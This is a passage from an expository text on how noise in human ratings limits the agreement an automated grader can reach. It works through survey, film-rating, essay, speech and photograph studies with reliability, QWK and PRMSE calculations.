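If the recorded answers are spread evenly from 1 to 10, a regression that has learned nothing and predicts 5.5 for everybody has an error of 2.87 points. The simulation produces an error of that size when the noise is a little over ±6, where balanced accuracy is about 48%. Guessing the category is right 33% of the time, so a model with no information would seem to have captured about 70% (33/48) of what can be predicted.

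The method still gives an upper limit on the noise, which can't be larger than the total error, at least if that error is measured on customers whose answers weren't used to fit the regression. So if the simulation's other assumptions hold, ±2.5 is the most noise the bank's data could contain, and 0.65 is the *lowest* value the ceiling could have. Cohen and colleagues read 0.65 as the highest accuracy a model could reach.

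### The shape of the noise and the ends of the scale

The simulation also assumes that every error within the range is equally likely. With noise of ±3, a customer whose true score is 7 answers 4 as often as 7, which is hard to believe. Suppose instead that five people in six answer with exactly their true score, and the rest miss by two points, half upward and half downward. The regression error is then 0.74, almost the same as the 0.77 for uniform noise of ±1, but balanced accuracy is 0.91 rather than 0.81. Two surveys can therefore have nearly the same regression error but quite different ceilings on balanced accuracy, and a single round of answers rarely shows which kind of noise it contains.

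At the ends of the scale, errors can go in only one direction. A simulated customer with a true score of 10 and noise of ±1 answers 9.67 on average, so if the true score is defined as the average over endless repetitions, it is 9.67. Errors are also smaller near the ends. With noise of ±3, the standard deviation of a customer's answers is 2.0 in the middle of the scale but only 1.1 at 10. This matters for the bank because 10 was the most common answer in its survey. It matters more on a scale from 1 to 5, where noise of ±2 can push answers past an end of the scale for every true score except 3.

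With enough noise, the true category is no longer the best prediction for every score. At ±3, a customer with a true score of 8 is equally likely to land on 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11, and the 11 becomes a 10. Three of these seven outcomes fall in the top category and two in each of the others, so predicting "promoter" gives the highest plain accuracy. For a true 7, the best prediction is "detractor", so the best strategy never predicts the middle category. If all ten true scores are equally common, this strategy is right 73% of the time, while predicting the true category is right 70% of the time. The simulated accuracy of the true category is therefore a little below the real ceiling.

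The ceiling also depends on where the category boundaries fall. Cohen and colleagues tried every way of cutting the scale into three and found that accuracy differed by 0.15 to 0.2 at the same noise level. Accuracy was lowest with narrow middle categories, because even small errors move answers out of them. With noise of ±1, cutting the scale into 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10 would raise the ceiling from 0.81 to 0.87 without anyone answering more consistently. A developer who turns grades from 1 to 5 into "fail", "borderline" and "pass" is also choosing boundaries that affect the ceiling.

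Noise affects averages much less. The bank's summary figure, the *Net Promoter Score*, is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. In the simulation it never moved by more than about a tenth, because both groups grew as the middle one shrank. Grades that are too noisy to test an automated grader on individual outputs may therefore still be good enough to compare two chatbots' average grades.

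### A second survey as a check

Cohen and colleagues looked for independent support in a survey that asked about 200 of the bank's employees, in more than 50 cities, to rate the city they lived in. It also asked for the highest and lowest ratings they would ever give in a survey like this. The highest averaged 9.1 ± 2.3 and the lowest 2.2 ± 3.5, where the ranges are two standard deviations across employees. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is spread between people, but they use it as a first approximation to the noise within one person and note that it is similar to the ±2.5 from the customer survey.

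The resemblance is weak evidence. An employee who never gives more than an 8 may follow that rule in every survey. If so, the employee adds to the spread between people, as a severe grader does, but isn't answering at random. The numbers also measure different things, since ±2.3 is two standard deviations and ±2.5 is the full range of a uniform distribution.

The employees then rated their city again on a scale with a short description beside each number, such as "My city is a decent place" for a 7. Their answers spread more evenly over the scale, and Cohen and colleagues recommend such descriptions to reduce random error. Descriptions may well help, and fully labelled scales looked more reliable in Alwin and Krosnick's data. But an even spread doesn't show that the answers are consistent, because people choosing numbers at random would also produce an even spread.

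### Asking people to rate the same film again

Researchers who build recommender systems, which predict how a user will rate films or products, have faced the same question for longer. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) observed that many new algorithms, once carefully tuned, predicted film ratings with an average error of about 0.73 points on a five-point scale. The paper speculated that the field was reaching a "magic barrier", beyond which the natural variability of people's ratings prevents much improvement. The similar errors alone could not show this, because the algorithms might all have been missing the same things. The paper also cited a 1995 experiment in which users rated the same films inconsistently at different times, and later researchers built on that kind of evidence.

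*Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines the barrier as the lowest error to expect from any recommendation algorithm, and proposes estimating it by asking users about items they have already rated. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, describe such a study on Moviepilot, a commercial film site with more than a million users and a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. From mid-April to early May 2011, users re-rated films drawn at random from those they had rated before. They could skip films but had to rate at least 20. The site stored the new ratings separately, so they didn't affect anyone's recommendations. In total, 306 users gave 6,299 new ratings across 2,329 films, and each new rating was paired with an old one.

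The barrier is the square root of the average noise variance, because a perfect predictor would give each user's expected rating for each film, and its only remaining error would be the user's random variation. Calculating the barrier requires no model of the users, so a poor algorithm can't distort the result.

If a user rates a film 7 and later 8, the unbiased estimate of the noise variance is half the squared difference, or 0.5, for the same reason that the simple response variance is half the gross difference rate. Said and Bellogín's procedure instead takes the average squared distance from the pair's mean, which is 0.25. *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, by Bellogín, Said and de Vries, uses the whole squared difference, which is 1. The barrier is the square root of the variance, so if every pair looked like this one, it would be 0.5 by Said and Bellogín's procedure, 1.0 by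 the *Magic Barrier* formula and 0.71 by the unbiased estimate. Anyone who borrows a published barrier needs to know which formula produced it.

The Moviepilot design also counts a real change of taste as noise, because the first rating could be much older than the second. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, avoided most of this problem by collecting all the ratings within one experiment. They had 67 crowdworkers rate five film and television trailers five times each, with five other trailers mixed in to interfere with their memory. People gave a trailer the same rating all five times in about 35% of cases. They used two different ratings in about half of cases, and three or more in 15%.

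Jasberg and Sizov put the barrier at about 0.73 points on a five-star scale. They used only the 213 of 335 person-trailer pairs in which the rating changed at least once, which makes the barrier too high. But their variance formula divides by five, the number of ratings, instead of the four needed for an unbiased estimate, which makes it too low. Correcting both gives about 0.65.

They also stress that even a perfect predictor's error would change from one round of ratings to the next. With 213 ratings, the standard deviation of that error was about 0.055, so an error from roughly 0.63 to 0.84 would be unremarkable. In their experiment, the ranking of three artificial recommenders, one of them perfect by construction, depended on which round supplied the ratings. A system can therefore beat the barrier by luck in one small test, and a developer shouldn't use such a test to choose between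 two good systems.

Jasberg and Sizov then applied the noise they had measured to the Netflix Prize, a large international contest to predict film ratings. They estimated a barrier of 0.669, while the winning entry had an error of 0.857. The estimate assumes that Netflix users rating films are as inconsistent as 67 crowdworkers rating trailers, so the barrier is only a rough figure. If it is about right, noise makes up 61% of the winner's squared error, and the rest is what the winner failed to predict. The matching method from the bank survey would have counted all of the winner's squared error as noise.

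### Can one round at least identify the noisy people?

Re-rating studies are rare because they are laborious, so Bellogín and colleagues looked for a substitute in ordinary ratings. They call a user *coherent* if the user's ratings vary little among films of the same kind, such as comedies or horror films. On Moviepilot, where re-ratings were available as a check, more coherent users tended to be more consistent. The rank correlation between coherence and a user's own barrier was between −0.39 and −0.46, depending on how the films were grouped. The overall spread of a user's ratings, ignoring the kind of film, gave a correlation of −0.43, so the grouping added little.

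A recommender trained on all users' ratings also had a smaller error for the more coherent half of users than for the rest (20.1 against 26.3, on a scale rescaled to 100 points). But a user who gives nearly every film a 7 is easy to predict and will probably repeat the 7, whether or not the rating is informative about the film. A user who sees real differences between comedies will look incoherent. The measure can help to choose whose ratings to check first, but it doesn't estimate how much noise the ratings contain, which a ceiling requires.

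### One grade per output

A developer who has one human grade for each output can't use the automated grader's own errors in place of the bank's regression, because the estimated ceiling would always equal that grader's correlation with the human grades. Suppose the human grades have a variance of 1.5 and the automated grader, after a linear correction, has a mean squared error of 0.9. Its correlation with the human grades is then √(1 − 0.9 / 1.5), or 0.63. If all of the error were noise in the human grades, their reliability would be 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.40, and the highest possible correlation would be √0.40, which is also 0.63. A worse automated grader would have a larger error and therefore a lower estimated ceiling, which it would again appear to reach.

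If none of the error were noise, the ceiling would be 1. The single round of grades is therefore consistent with any ceiling from 0.63 to 1. The lower figure is just what the automated grader has already achieved, so a better one would raise it. If five different automated graders all stop at 0.63, that is some evidence of noise in the human grades, but language models can share blind spots, as the early film recommenders could.

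Grading some of the outputs a second time narrows the range much faster. If the noise is roughly normal, regrading 100 outputs gives its standard deviation to within about 14%, with 95% confidence. For a set of 1,000 outputs, that means 10% more grading. The developer should draw the 100 at random, because regrading only the outputs where the human and automated graders disagreed would pick out unusually noisy grades.

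An automated grader usually has to match a pool of graders, so the second grade should come from a different member of that pool who hasn't seen the first. Asking the same person again measures the relevant noise for a film recommender, because it predicts one particular user's answers.

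## From grader reliability to a ceiling on agreement

A second round of grades gives an estimate of reliability. A developer can use the square-root rule that Alwin and Krosnick state to convert this estimate into the agreement to expect from a good automated grader. Using the rule means assuming all of its few premises, which may not hold for the graders at hand.

### The premises and the derivation

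1. Each output has one true score, the average grade it would get from the population of graders.
2. Errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score.
3. The errors of different graders on the same output are independent.
4. Graders are interchangeable draws from one population, so no grader is more reliable than another.
5. Graders use the scale in the same way throughout, so an output would have the same chances of each grade on the first day as on the last.

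Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the ceiling for essay scoring from much the same assumptions. Let T be an output's true score and e the error in one grade, so that the grade is T + e. If J graders score the output, their average grade Y is T plus the average of J errors. Independent errors partly cancel, so

Var(Y) = Var(T) + Var(e) / J.

The reliability of the average, written R_J, is the share of this variance that comes from true scores, or Var(T) / Var(Y). Because errors are unrelated to true scores, the covariance of T and Y is simply Var(T). The correlation between them is therefore

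Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(Y)) = √R_J.

An automated grader that reported the true score of every output would reach this correlation, √R_J. A grader whose scores correlate at q with the true scores reaches q × √R_J, because it can't predict the human graders' errors. Since q is at most 1, √R_J is the ceiling.

Developers often want only to replace one human grader. Uto calls an automated grader *human-like* if it makes as much error as a single human. Such a grader's scores have a correlation of √R₁ with the true scores and √(R₁ × R_J) with the average of J human graders, where R₁ is the reliability of a single human's grade and R_J is the reliability of that average.

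Dividing the error variance by J requires the independence premise, because averaging doesn't shrink errors that all graders share. The premise that graders are interchangeable determines which reliability to use. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated three human graders who each scored 120 written requests by language learners. The variance was 0.87 for true scores, 0.15 for differences in severity and 0.39 for the remaining error. When the same people grade every output, severity shifts all the averages equally and doesn't affect the correlation, so the reliability of a single grade is 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.39), or 0.69. If each output went to a different grader drawn at random, severity would count as error and the reliability would be 0.62, which would lower the ceiling against a single grade from 0.83 to 0.79.

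### A single-grade reliability of 0.50

Suppose true scores and errors both have a variance of 1, so a single grade has a reliability of 0.50. Two human graders then correlate at 0.50. The average of their grades has a variance of 1 + 1/2 and a reliability of 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. The ceiling on an automated grader's correlation with that average is √0.67, or 0.82, and a human-like automated grader would reach √(0.50 × 0.67), or 0.58.

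The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability for any number of graders:

R_J = J × R₁ / (1 + (J − 1) × R₁).

| Graders per output | Reliability of their average | Human-like level | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Two human graders correlate at 0.50 in every row. As the number of graders grows, the ceiling approaches 1, but the human-like level approaches only 0.71, because averaging more graders' scores doesn't reduce a human-like grader's own error. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how models represent meaning, single human ratings had reliabilities of only 0.25 to 0.40, but averages of eight ratings reached 0.72 to 0.84, which puts the ceiling between 0.85 and 0.92.

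These figures are correlations. To convert them to QWK, Uto uses an approximation that multiplies the correlation r by a penalty for unequal averages (m) and unequal spreads (s, the standard deviation):

QWK ≈ r × 2 × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²).

In the ten-output example, this gives 2.1 / 3.1, or 0.68, for graders A and C, whose correlation is 1.00. The direct calculation gives the same value. When averages and spreads match, the penalty is zero and the ceiling on QWK equals the ceiling on the correlation.

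True scores don't quite meet that condition, because they vary less than averages that contain error. With two graders and a reliability of 0.50, an automated grader that reported the exact true scores would get a QWK of 0.80. To reach 0.82, it would have to spread its grades further from the mean, which would make them less accurate estimates of the true scores.

### Essay scores

Uto first tested the formulas on 1,000 simulated essays, each with a true score from 0 to 10. Two simulated graders each gave the true score plus a random error, rounded and kept within the scale. The target was the rounded average of the two grades. The last column shows the QWK between the true scores and this target, averaged over 100 repetitions.

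| Standard deviation of the errors | QWK between graders | Human-like level | Estimated ceiling | QWK of the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.749 | 0.901 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.482 | 0.563 | 0.806 | 0.797 |

The estimated ceiling was about 0.01 too high, which is close enough for practical use. However, the simulation generated all graders' errors independently from the same distribution, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether real graders' errors follow that pattern.

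Uto then applied the formulas to two public collections of essays in which each essay has two human grades. ASAP contains school essays on eight tasks, with 723 to 1,805 essays per task. ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners. Two graders, drawn at random from 26 trained graders, graded each essay on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. Uto trained a standard scoring model based on BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and also cited published results for two stronger systems, NPCR on ASAP and MTAA on ELLIPSE. All the figures are QWK.

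| Essays | Between humans | Human-like level | Ceiling | BERT | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, average of eight tasks | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| ASAP, task 4 | 0.851 | 0.885 | 0.959 | 0.764 | 0.851 |
| ASAP, task 8 | 0.629 | 0.697 | 0.879 | 0.723 | 0.779 |
| ELLIPSE, average of six traits | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

The ELLIPSE averages nearly match the example with a reliability of 0.50. On ELLIPSE, BERT exceeded the agreement between humans but fell short of the human-like level, which MTAA exceeded on every trait. No model reached the ceiling on any task or trait. The stronger systems' results are only roughly comparable, because NPCR seems to have used a slightly different target for most tasks and MTAA a different split of the essays.

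Tasks 4 and 8 show that agreement between humans can be a misleading standard. BERT's QWK was lower on task 8 than on task 4, yet it was 0.09 above the human figure on task 8 and 0.09 below it on task 4. Most of that reversal came from the human graders, who agreed much less on task 8.

### Why agreement between humans isn't a ceiling

When two people grade the same work, each set of grades contains the full error of a single grader. Averaging their grades halves the error variance, and an automated grader may add less error than a person would. The automated grader can therefore agree with the average better than the two people agree with each other.

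An automated grader can even match the agreement between two human graders while being worse than either of them. With a reliability of 0.50, one human grader correlates with the true scores at √0.50, or 0.71. An automated grader that correlates with the true scores at only 0.61 would correlate with the average of the two humans at 0.61 × 0.82, or 0.50, the same as the agreement between the humans. On ELLIPSE, BERT's average correlation was 0.571, well above the human agreement of 0.501. Dividing 0.571 by the ceiling of 0.816 gives a correlation of 0.70 with the true scores, about the same as one human grader.

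*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) makes this uneven comparison on AI outputs. Sixteen experts graded the outputs from 1 to 5, and a language model's grades correlated with the experts' average more strongly than the experts' grades correlated with one another. But as in the code-readability study, the model was compared with an average, which is less noisy than a single expert's grades. Testing whether the model could replace an expert would require comparing each expert with the average of the other fifteen.

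When an expert is compared with the average grade, the average should exclude that expert's own grade. With two experts whose individual grades have a reliability of 0.50, each expert correlates with the average of both at 0.87. This exceeds the ceiling of 0.82 for a perfect automated grader because the expert's own error appears on both sides of the comparison.

He and colleagues compared each human grader with the others on the code-readability ratings and two more software-engineering datasets. On all three, the best language-model grader from the original study fell below the human level overall. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were not consistently better. On code summaries where the human graders disagreed, GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge the content better than people. He and colleagues then replaced the model with a human grader whose grades had not been used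 to select the disputed summaries, and this person showed the same advantage. Selecting outputs on which graders disagree partly selects those on which their errors happened to be large, so a new grader, whose errors on these outputs are of ordinary size, looks better by comparison.

Some papers also use "ceiling" for the agreement of one human with the others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both this agreement and a ceiling based on reliability under the same name. One human's agreement with the others is a human-like level of agreement, which a good automated grader can exceed.

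### Eighty graders per speech and seven per photograph

With only two grades per item, it is hard to tell whether graders are interchangeable. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used 140 short English speeches, nearly all by learners, each rated from 0 to 10 by about 80 trained people. For fluency, the average of all the ratings had a reliability of 0.979, but a single rating had a reliability of only 0.371. The ceiling is therefore 0.99 and the human-like level is 0.60.

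Uehara also measured the human-like level directly, by correlating each person's ratings with the consensus. The mean was 0.62, close to the formula's prediction, but the median was 0.73 and the best rater reached 0.88. If all raters were equally reliable, chance would put most of them between about 0.49 and 0.71. So the raters differed in reliability, and a minority with very low agreement pulled the mean down. The formula predicted the mean well, but few raters were close to it, and the median of 0.73 is a fairer standard for an automated scorer meant to replace a typical rater.

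Uehara's automated scorer, which combines measurements of pauses and speaking speed with a language model's judgement, reached a correlation of 0.818 with the consensus on the 130 learner speeches with usable audio. It agreed with the consensus more closely than 81% of the raters did. Dividing 0.818 by the ceiling gives a correlation of about 0.83 with the true scores, which leaves roughly a third of their variance unexplained. Noise in the human ratings can't account for that, because averaging 80 ratings removes nearly all of it.

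Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, studied a much noisier judgement. In 70 sessions, people rated from 1 to 5 how safe they would feel in the places shown in 494 street photographs. Two people who rated the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The researchers randomly split each photograph's ratings into two halves and found a correlation of 0.356 between the halves' averages. Using the Spearman-Brown formula, this gives a reliability of 0.525 for the average of all a photograph's ratings. They estimated the reliability of a single rating at 0.138.

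The ceiling is the square root of 0.525, which is 0.725, although the paper prints 0.737. Both figures are approximate because most photographs had about five ratings and 16 had about 64. The automated classifier's correlation with the average ratings was only 0.262, little more than a third of the ceiling. A second classifier, 44% better on the development benchmark, did no better on these photographs (0.250). Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a constraint outside the models limited both. Rater disagreement can't be that constraint, since it would still allow a correlation above 0.7. The training set is a more likely cause, as it contained only 49 images from elsewhere.

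None of these studies grades AI outputs. Uto used essays and Uehara used speeches, all produced by people, and Parkinson and colleagues used photographs of streets. The studies show that the formulas work on real ratings, and they show how the results can mislead, but their reliability figures don't apply to chatbot answers.

Reliability varies widely among AI outputs too. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people graded AI-written interpretations of what others had said, and the reliability of a single grade ranged from 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion. The 0.50 in the example is therefore realistic. It is a little optimistic if differences in grader severity count as error, because these figures exclude them.

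At the other extreme, the grades that nine people gave 300 AI responses in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The ceiling on an automated grader's correlation with their average grade is above 0.99, so noise in the human grades can't explain a poor result. Agreement this high is unusual for open-ended text. It could mean that the responses differed enormously in quality, or that the graders didn't work independently.

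### Estimating accuracy against the true scores

A developer can also estimate directly how well an automated grader predicts the true scores. The *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE), which researchers in educational testing developed, is

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against the true scores) / (variance of the true scores).

It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for an automated grader that does no better than giving every output the average grade. Nobody can observe true scores, but two grades per output are enough to estimate the fraction's numerator and denominator.

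In the earlier example of two graders with a reliability of 0.50, half the mean squared difference between their grades estimates the error variance of one grade. That variance is 1, so the average of the two grades has an error variance of 0.5. If the automated grader's mean squared error against that average is 0.7, human error accounts for 0.5 of it, leaving an error of 0.2 against the true scores. The averages have a variance of 1.5, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 1 for the true scores. The PRMSE is 1 − 0.2 / 1, or 0.80. Without correcting for human error, the share of variance explained would be 1 − 0.7 / 1.5, or 0.53.

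In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) tested the correction on 10,000 simulated responses. They built an automated scorer that explained 80% of the variance in true scores and compared it with pairs of human graders of varying quality. The two graders' scores correlated at 0.40 in the least reliable pairs and 0.80 in the most reliable.

| Measure for the same automated scorer | Range across the human pairs |
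|---|---|
| Share of variance explained in the human average | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| PRMSE | 0.76 to 0.82 |

The scorer's correlation with the human average also rose with the quality of the graders, from 0.69 to 0.86. A common adjustment subtracts human-machine agreement from human-human agreement. When scorers were evaluated against different pairs of human graders, this adjustment still ranked some nearly perfect scorers below mediocre ones, while PRMSE ranked them correctly.

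PRMSE also penalises a constant offset. If grader A's ten grades were the true scores, grader C, who is always one point lower, would have a PRMSE of only 0.05 despite a perfect correlation. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, write PRMSE as the squared correlation with the true scores, minus a penalty for a difference in averages, minus a penalty for the wrong spread. They estimate that correlation by dividing the correlation with one human's grades by the square root of the correlation between two humans.

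The machine scores that maximize PRMSE are less spread out than the human grades. An essay with a very high human grade probably benefited from grading error, so its true score tends to be closer to the average. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), language models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1, a rise of 1.85 points over five points of human grade. Perfect estimates of the true scores would rise with the human grades at a rate equal to the reliability of those grades. Noise in the human grades could therefore explain all of the models' narrower spread only if the reliability were about 0.37.

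PRMSE has no accepted pass mark. Testing programmes often require a QWK or correlation of at least 0.70 with human grades, on the reasoning that this corresponds to about half the variance. A PRMSE of 0.70 is a different standard, because it means the grader accounts for 70% of the variance in the true scores. Some developers of language-model graders have begun to use PRMSE. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), for example, uses it for school assessments.

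The estimate needs many double-graded outputs. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if the graders correlate above 0.65, and this number matters more than the percentage of outputs that are double-graded. Regrading 100 outputs gives a rough idea of the noise but is not enough here, because an error in the noise estimate affects both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. With 100 double-graded responses and graders who correlated at 0.40, some estimates came out around 1.6, although the true PRMSE can't exceed 1. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a PRMSE of 0.25 but a QWK of 0.86 and nearly equal averages. Those figures are hard to reconcile if they come from a single set of responses, and an unstable estimate is a likely cause.

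A high correlation with the true scores doesn't rule out a systematic fault either. Kishore's simulated language models had a built-in preference for long answers, which the human graders didn't share. The models' combined score still correlated at 0.88 with the average of three humans. The ceiling was 0.93, so the correlation with the true scores was about 0.94. The preference showed up only in a separate check of whether the gap between automated and human scores varied with answer length.

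### When the outputs are similar in quality

Reliability depends on how much the outputs differ in quality, so the ceiling is lower when they are similar, even if the graders are just as careful. In the table below, two graders score each output, and the variance of their errors is always 1. In the second column, the standard deviation of the true scores is halved, which cuts their variance from 1 to 0.25. The last row is for an automated grader whose mean squared error against the true scores is 0.2 in both cases.

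| | Varied outputs | Similar outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two humans | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Human-like level | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| PRMSE of the automated grader | 0.80 | 0.20 |

An automated grader with a correlation of 0.55 would be close to perfect on the similar outputs and mediocre on the varied ones. PRMSE corrects for noise in the human grades, but it still depends on how varied the outputs are, because it divides the error by the variance of the true scores. Although the error is 0.2 in both columns, the PRMSE falls from 0.80 for the varied outputs to 0.20 for the similar ones.

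This is common in AI evaluation because developers often compare several good models or successive versions of one model. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic measures of text quality, cites evidence that these measures correlate less with human judgement among the best systems and among systems that perform alike. In the study with sixteen experts, both the experts and the language model gave nearly top marks on one criterion, so there was little variation to correlate.

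A developer should therefore estimate reliability on the same mix of outputs used to test the automated grader. If the estimate comes from outputs that include some very bad ones and the test contains only good ones, the ceiling will be too high, and the automated grader will seem to have more room for improvement than it does. It helps to report the average error in points alongside the correlation, because the average error doesn't change just because the outputs vary more or less in quality.

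### Why the ceiling doesn't give a rate of exact agreement

A correlation ceiling of 0.82 doesn't mean an automated grader could match 82% of the human grades. The share it could match also depends on the shape of the error distribution, as with the bank's three categories, and reliability captures only the errors' variance.

Suppose half of a set of outputs have a true score of 2 and the other half have a true score of 4. The table shows two ways single human grades could vary around these scores. In both, the errors average zero and have a variance of 1, so the reliability is 0.50 and the ceiling on correlation with a single grade is 0.71.

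| | Grades for outputs with true score 2 | Grades for outputs with true score 4 | Highest exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders divided | 1 (50%), 3 (50%) | 3 (50%), 5 (50%) | 50% |
| Graders mostly agreed | 1 (25%), 2 (67%), 5 (8%) | 5 (25%), 4 (67%), 1 (8%) | 67% |

When the graders are divided, an automated grader that reported the true scores would never match a human grade, because nobody gives a 2 or a 4. It would still reach the correlation ceiling, but to reach 50% exact agreement it would have to report one of the grades that people give.

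Casabianca and colleagues found a similar gap in real test data. They altered the automated scores on one writing question and checked how many students stayed in the same proficiency level, out of four levels. On their shortest version of the test, spreading the scores out too widely gave a PRMSE of 0.68, and 99% of students kept their level. Shifting the scores upwards gave almost the same PRMSE, 0.66, but only 92% of students kept their level.

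Calculating the ceiling on exact agreement requires the probability of each grade for each output. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses this approach for emotion labels in short texts. If the target is one grader's label, the best prediction for each text is its most likely label, and the ceiling is the average probability of that label across texts.

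Estimating these probabilities takes many graders per output. If an output were equally likely to get any grade from 1 to 5, the best prediction would be right 20% of the time. But with only three graders, the most common grade would have an average share of 52%, because each grade has a share of a third even when all three graders disagree. Inoshita's main dataset has about 3.4 labels per text. With emotions sorted into seven categories, estimates of the unavoidable error range from 26% to 39%, depending on how they correct for the small number of labels. This puts the highest possible accuracy between 61% and 74%.

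## Which part of grader disagreement is irreducible

The square-root rule treats every difference between graders as error that no automated grader could predict. If some differences are predictable, the ceiling is too low, and an automated grader that has learned which graders are strict can beat it. The rule also treats whatever graders agree on as correct, so the ceiling is too high when they all make the same mistake. Even an automated grader that judges quality perfectly can then fall short of it.

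### Separating the parts of a grade

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variance of scores among its sources. Human grades of AI outputs have four sources of variance. True scores vary from one output to the next, and graders vary in severity. A grader can also react to a particular output in a way that others don't. A nurse, for example, might always mark down the vaccine answer for a detail about side effects that other graders overlook. This *grader-by-output* part is as stable as severity, but it raises some of a person's grades and lowers others. The fourth source is within-grader noise, where the same person grades the same output differently on another day.

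Suppose grades have a total variance of 2, with 1 from true scores, 0.2 from severity, 0.4 from the grader-by-output part and 0.4 from within-grader noise. If outputs are assigned to graders at random, two different people's grades of the same output share only the true score and correlate at 1 / 2, or 0.50. Two independent grades of that output from one person also share severity and the grader-by-output part, so they correlate at 1.6 / 2, or 0.80. The difference between these correlations, 0.30, is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between graders. The spread of the graders' averages over many outputs shows how much of that share is severity.

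| Design | What it separates |
|---|---|
| One grade per output | Nothing |
| Two different graders per output, drawn at random | True scores from everything else |
| One grader scores every output twice | Noise from that grader's stable opinion |
| Several graders score every output once | True scores and severity, but the grader-by-output part stays mixed with noise |
| Several graders score every output twice | All four parts |

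The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter uses the example of models answering test questions to explain why repetition is needed. After a single trial, a model's peculiar strength on one question looks the same as a lucky guess. Likewise, a single grade can't show whether the nurse has a firm objection or was in a bad mood.

If the same people grade every output, differences in their severity don't affect a correlation. The remaining error, which Kishore calls *relative error*, changes the rank order of the outputs. A ceiling on exact agreement has to account for both severity and relative error.

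A second grade reduces error more when it comes from a different person. When the same people grade every output, the relative error variance of a single grade is 0.8, made up of 0.4 from noise and 0.4 from the other part of the disagreement. Averaging two grades from one person halves only the noise and leaves 0.6, while averaging one grade each from two people halves both parts and leaves 0.4. Having the same person grade an output twice is still the only way to measure the noise.

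### When the automated grader knows who is grading

In this example, an automated grader that is given only the output has a ceiling of √0.50, or 0.71, against a single human grade. If it is also given the human grader's identity and has fully learned that person's habits, it can predict 1.6 of the 2 units of variance, which raises its ceiling to √0.80, or 0.89.

Severity is the easier part to learn. Knowing only each grader's severity would raise the ceiling to √0.60, or 0.77. An automated grader that already predicted the true scores could recover 80% of the variance in severity from 16 earlier grades per person. The grader-by-output part takes much more data to learn, because the automated grader has to learn which features of an output each person reacts to.

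The ceiling of 0.71 still applies for a developer who wants to replace a whole pool of graders, because a particular grader's habits are unrelated to the output's quality. But a model can learn those habits even without data on who graded what. If one strict person graded all the medical answers, a model trained on those grades will give medical answers lower grades. It can then exceed 0.71 on new grades from the same people without measuring quality any better. Assigning outputs to graders at random prevents this.

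Several studies suggest that the stable part is substantial. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their pairwise kappas were only 0.31 to 0.41, and their habits differed, with one choosing "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". In the case study of *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came mainly from stable tendencies of individual graders and from pairs of graders who consistently read things alike or differently. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes much of the label variation to how individual graders react to certain items, more than to the graders' characteristics or the items alone. That finding is consistent with a large grader-by-output part, but only repeated grading can distinguish such reactions from noise.

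Models have predicted individual graders less accurately than is mathematically possible. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites several studies in which modelling each person's labels worked better than using the majority vote. But a model in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) did not accurately predict even an obvious habit of two people, who often chose "no relation" when the link between two pieces of text was hard to interpret.

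*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of yes-or-no or ordinal ratings. The algorithms predicted ratings less accurately for people who often disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the mean squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared range of the scale, or 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. People whose ratings are merely noisy also disagree more often, so this result doesn't show that the algorithms missed a learnable pattern. However, the algorithms did no better on people who had supplied more ratings. If the algorithms had been learning individual tastes, more ratings should have helped.

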